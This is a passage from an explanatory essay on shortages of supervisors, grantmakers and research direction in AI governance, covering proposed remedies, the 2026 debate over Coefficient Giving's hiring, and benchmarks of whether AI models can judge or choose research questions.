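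Real organizations may have good reasons to leave places empty. For example, the only supervisor still free may study Chinese AI policy when the best remaining applicant wants to work on American liability law. A programme might also count a desk and a stipend as a place even if it has nobody to supervise the person. The reviewer who reported the unfilled places did not define capacity, but promised to publish the underlying research soon. Without that research, readers cannot tell how many places were empty or whether each had a supervisor.

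Governance employers also face restrictions unrelated to supervision. Many jobs require people to live in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. The reviewer also suspected that a lack of senior operations staff can stop an organization from growing, since one good head of operations might allow it to hire several more researchers.

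There is some evidence from technical safety that plenty of people are willing to supervise. According to MATS figures in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the fellowship accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent of applicants for its winter 2026 programme. MATS may have rejected many of the others because they were not good enough, or because it had too few places for juniors. Mentoring for MATS is also easier than hiring, because the mentor's organization does not have to employ the junior.

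A simple survey could show whether AI governance is different, by asking established people in the field how many hours a month they spend mentoring and whether a few more hours would do more good than the work they would give up. Nobody appears to have published one.

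## Proposed remedies and the dispute over growth

Most of the proposed remedies would give juniors more supervision. Few would produce more people who can choose good questions.

### Finding experienced people

An organization can gain a senior researcher quickly by recruiting one from a nearby field. Anderljung proposed in 2020 that organizations look for established researchers who work on neighbouring topics and seem interested in AI governance, and offer them an interesting agenda, excellent collaborators and possibly funding. These researchers need much less training than students, and they have already shown their ability in their own field.

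The usual objection to recruiting established researchers is that they rarely change direction, while students do so easily. Anderljung agreed, but thought the field had not tried hard enough to attract them. Part of the problem was social, because someone with ten years' experience may feel out of place in effective altruism groups, whose members tend to be very young. Anderljung suggested more conferences on specialist topics, where researchers could see how their existing work fits in. GovAI now sometimes adjusts its summer fellowship for exceptional senior candidates, who may be unable to spend three months in London.

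Recruiting outsiders helps more with supervision than with agenda-setting. Muehlhauser found it hard to design useful projects for people who did not share the funder's aims, and a newly recruited professor may also struggle to design them until somebody explains which questions matter and why. Recruiting outsiders works best where the question is already clear. According to Anderljung, people in the field preferred conceptually hard problems and so neglected a lot of valuable work, including rigorous historical case studies and detailed study of important actors such as China. A historian can write a good account of how governments controlled an earlier technology without adopting particular views about the far future.

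It is easier to get outside experts to supervise juniors than to hire them. GovAI's staff and the outside experts in its network cover subjects as different as economics, US-China relations and AI forecasting, so a fellow with an unusual topic is more likely to find someone who understands it. In the invented example from the previous section, ten outside experts who took one junior each raised the number of places from 15 to 25. But an expert on chip exports may not know which project would be most useful to GovAI's audience. Research managers and other staff help fellows decide that, so outside supervisors reduce staff's work but do not eliminate it.

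### Making senior time go further

Research managers can take over some of a supervisor's tasks and teach juniors to use less of the supervisor's time. Anderljung advised people who wanted comments on a draft to tell the reader which parts to focus on, or to send only the questions the reader could best answer. Some busy people find it much easier to comment after hearing a talk, while others prefer to work entirely in writing. Anderljung also recommended outlining early and often. A supervisor can find the flaw in a one-page outline in minutes, before the junior has written 30 pages based on it.

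A research manager who does not know the subject can keep a project on schedule without noticing that its research question is not worth answering. Research managers therefore help more when a group lacks supervision than when it lacks good questions.

Established researchers could also spend more time mentoring. In the example, four more hours a week from each of the five seniors made room for five more juniors. But if seniors take those hours from the time they spend deciding what the group should study, they ease the shortage of supervision while worsening the shortage of research direction.

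Another option is to give each junior less time. The 60 hours a week in the example are enough for 15 juniors at 4 hours each or 30 at 2 hours each, but juniors who get less time may be less likely to become supervisors themselves. The example assumed that one in five would do so. The table shows what happens if that share falls.

| Hours per junior | Juniors | Share who later supervise | New supervisors |
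|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 1 in 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 in 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 in 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 in 15 | 2 |

Doubling the intake of juniors produces more supervisors only if the share who go on to supervise falls by less than half. Some juniors would probably do well with two hours of supervision a week, so a programme could start by reducing supervision for its most independent fellows.

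### Government placements and better references

MATS Research recommends giving trainees the government experience that employers want by placing them in congressional offices, agencies, think tanks or bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It considers this far more valuable than a solo policy project. Placements give trainees knowledge and contacts, both of which can lead to a job. However, the host office has to find someone to supervise the trainee, so part of the burden moves to another busy employer. Learning how government works is also different from learning to design a study.

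MATS's other main proposal for governance employers is a standard evaluation that supervisors would complete at the end of a fellowship, covering the fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help employers who know the supervisor's standards avoid hiring mistakes, but it would not create any new supervisors. The evaluations might also become less informative over time if supervisors, who want their fellows to find jobs, start to mark generously.

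Employers gave MATS conflicting advice about how long to observe candidates. Some said a three-month project was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research. A four-week trial may identify people who can already work independently, but it is too short to teach many others to do so.

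### Whether to recruit fewer juniors

If the number of supervisors limits how many juniors can be trained, attracting more newcomers lengthens the queue without producing more trained researchers. Organizations could advertise less and take fewer juniors until they have more supervisors.

GovAI rejected nearly all of the 18,000 applications it received in 2025. If each took two hours, applicants spent 36,000 hours on them, or about 18 years of full-time work. MATS warns that growing too fast can overwhelm the staff who guide participants.

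The main reply is that juniors later become supervisors. An organization that takes nobody for two years saves its seniors' time now but has fewer people to promote later. In the example, an intake of five would eventually yield only one supervisor, who would merely replace a departing senior. MATS likewise concludes that the priority is to develop people who can work with increasing autonomy and eventually mentor others.

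Newcomers can also gain experience elsewhere, as Flynn advised in 2017. Someone who spends three years in a ministry or a law firm uses none of the field's scarce supervision, and may return with the knowledge of institutions that governance employers want. This only works if employers recognize the experience, and several of the mid-career applicants described earlier found that employers did not.

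Another argument for training people early is that demand can rise suddenly, for example when governments adopt new AI laws. Juniors may need years to become supervisors, so a field that trains people only for current vacancies will be short of supervisors whenever demand jumps.

These replies are good reasons to keep training juniors, but they do not justify encouraging more people to apply. GovAI already receives more than 200 applications for each seasonal place. Extra applications help it only if they come from better candidates than the ones it would otherwise accept.

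### The argument over Coefficient Giving's hiring

In May 2026, the field's largest funder appealed for staff to work as grantmakers, who decide which people and projects a funder should support. The appeal set off a long argument about whether such shortages are real. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years. Most of this money depended on very few advisers who could find and vet projects.

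A new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, according to Muehlhauser. Hiring one fewer grantmaker usually meant the money would go unspent for another year. The funder routinely hired fewer people than planned, and it had just extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

The blogger Scott Alexander was sceptical. In response to an earlier appeal by Julian Hazell, a grantmaker on Muehlhauser's team, he had asked why charities could not hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. Hazell answered that the scarce people were relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Alexander thought organizations should state this in their job advertisements. Otherwise, he argued, they plead for help, thousands of very smart people put a lot of effort into applying, and the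 organizations reply, in his words, "Oh no, not any of you guys". He had mostly stopped urging suitable friends to apply for such jobs.

Alexander also doubted that a lack of grantmakers was holding back funding, and named five organizations that could make good use of an extra $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers, who have sometimes included Alexander and may have much less experience in AI safety. They investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it does not, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

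Muehlhauser replied that Hazell's answer was not quite right. Senior and specialist posts required years of experience, but generalist posts often suited people straight out of university. Muehlhauser named four colleagues who had joined at about that stage and, within 18 months, had directed large sums and helped set strategy. However, the funder could hire only so many early-career people before it needed more experienced managers. Hazell agreed that grantmakers did not have to be senior but said senior people were still much scarcer, partly because of the need for managers. Hazell added that many bright, motivated applicants lacked other traits the work required.

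As for the unspent money, Muehlhauser said that a good organization might still need funds because it wanted a wider range of donors, or because its extra projects fell below Coefficient Giving's standard. Some were waiting for a review that the funder had no staff to carry out. Most of the new employees' time would go into a slower kind of grantmaking than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, in which they would look for important gaps in the field, find someone to start a project that filled each one, and help that person get going.

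Readers asked why the funder did not hire the next-best candidate. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes did, but that it hired nobody below its standard, partly because managers' time was scarce. One reader suggested hiring more managers, and another doubted that a shortage of managers justified leaving millions of dollars unspent.

Some applicants thought the shortage was invented. One accused organizations of encouraging hopeless applications so they could boast about how few people they accepted. The same person later posted the rejection email for these jobs. According to the email, Coefficient Giving had received over 1,500 applications and advanced only a fraction of them, and the candidates who stood out had meaningful prior exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or similar fields.

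The email is consistent with a real shortage. A funder can receive 1,500 applications and still find too few people it wants to hire, and the email did not include the number it eventually hired. But the email does support Alexander's complaint about advertising. If prior exposure to the field matters so much, saying so clearly at the start would save many people the effort of applying.

Another reader tried to test the shortage by estimating that about 1,400 people worked in AI safety and 50 were full-time grantmakers. That made 28 people for each grantmaker, which did not sound like too many to the reader. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker objected that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field if they were funded. Creating a new organization also takes far more of a grantmaker's time than renewing a grant. Counting junior and senior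 researchers is similarly uninformative without knowing how much help each junior needs.

Muehlhauser's account of management probably applies to research groups too. Even if promising juniors do well soon after they arrive, an employer can run out of people to manage them. The two explanations for unfilled posts may also overlap. Coefficient Giving said too few candidates met its standard, but it kept the standard high partly because managers were busy. With more managers, it might have accepted some of the candidates it rejected.

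The comparison between grantmaking and research is limited because a think tank can check a junior's report before publishing it, while a busy manager may find it harder to check a recommendation to give someone $5 million. Employers therefore have more reason to be cautious when they hire grantmakers. The sums in grantmaking are also unusual, since a research group that leaves a junior post empty does not leave $30 million unspent.

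### Whether advocates are scarcer than researchers

Some people who lobby governments about AI think that researchers have already produced more good proposals than officials are willing to adopt, and that the field therefore mainly needs people who can explain the risks to officials and build support for action. They cite the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which experts have long recommended but the United States had still not made compulsory by mid-2026.

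The director of an advocacy group in Washington estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 200 full-time AI governance researchers and 56 full-time advocates. A policy paper cannot change a law unless someone persuades lawmakers to act on it, so with so few advocates, another researcher may add little. The director has an interest in this conclusion and did not publish the list behind the estimate. The estimate also leaves out much of the advocacy that researchers do themselves, such as briefing officials.

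The argument is convincing for DNA screening, where the proposal is clear and the obstacle is political. It is less convincing for chip export controls, which experienced people still disagree about. Successful lobbying for the wrong policy could be hard to undo, as Flynn warned.

If the advocates are right, organizations should train fewer people to write reports and more to work with officials. Newcomers to lobbying would still have to learn from people who have done it, and by the director's figures, such people may be rarer than senior researchers.

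### What automation could change

The organizations that MATS interviewed expect that within two to five years they will need fewer juniors for routine technical work, and that judgement, work with people and the ability to direct AI systems will become more important. Experienced engineers already get more out of AI tools than juniors, because they notice when AI-written code is badly designed and correct it. Juniors often accept such code, and someone has to rewrite it later.

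These predictions concern technical jobs, but something similar could happen in governance. AI can do much of the routine work through which research assistants at think tanks learn the trade. Seniors would then have less reason to take on juniors, though the field would still need some juniors to become senior. But AI could also help with supervision. If AI comments on drafts saved a supervisor one hour per junior each week, the organization in the example could take 20 juniors instead of 15.

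AI would relieve the shortage much more if it could also do what senior researchers do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models can judge research proposals in technical AI safety. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals in which one had scored clearly higher and the researchers felt confident. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the higher-scoring proposal 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and human researchers would reach an estimated 77 per cent.

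The gap may be smaller than it looks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, when the two proposals addressed different questions. A reader of *TASTE* on the LessWrong forum calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model had apparently done little reasoning and could not search the web. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which project would turn out better. The estimated agreement among the researchers themselves was 53 per cent before they discussed the proposals.

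AI does much better once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight problems in AI research, with the same limits on computing time. Both groups decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI system wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached results comparable to the best human attempts with less than half the computing time and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The problems had clear scores and quick feedback, which most governance questions lack.

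A test in political science comes closer to governance research. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders blindly compared the proposals with summaries of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 proposed more convincing research designs than Snyder's, but most chose less valuable questions.

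An AI model may therefore already be able to find the weak step in a junior's research plan, which is part of a supervisor's job. It is less likely to be able to identify when the junior should be working on something else. But the human graders in Hall and Myers's test did not consistently agree on which questions were better either. If experts cannot agree on what makes a good question, it is hard to train an AI to choose one, and hard for an employer to tell which senior researchers are good at choosing them.

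AI cannot yet take over a research organization's everyday work without close checking. In November 2026, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tried six models on its own staff's tasks. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

This could change before today's juniors become supervisors. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, the leading models' advantage, measured in computing time, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If AI learns to choose good research questions within a few years, organizations will gain less from training juniors to do it. If it does not, people with that skill will become more valuable, because each will be able to direct much more research.
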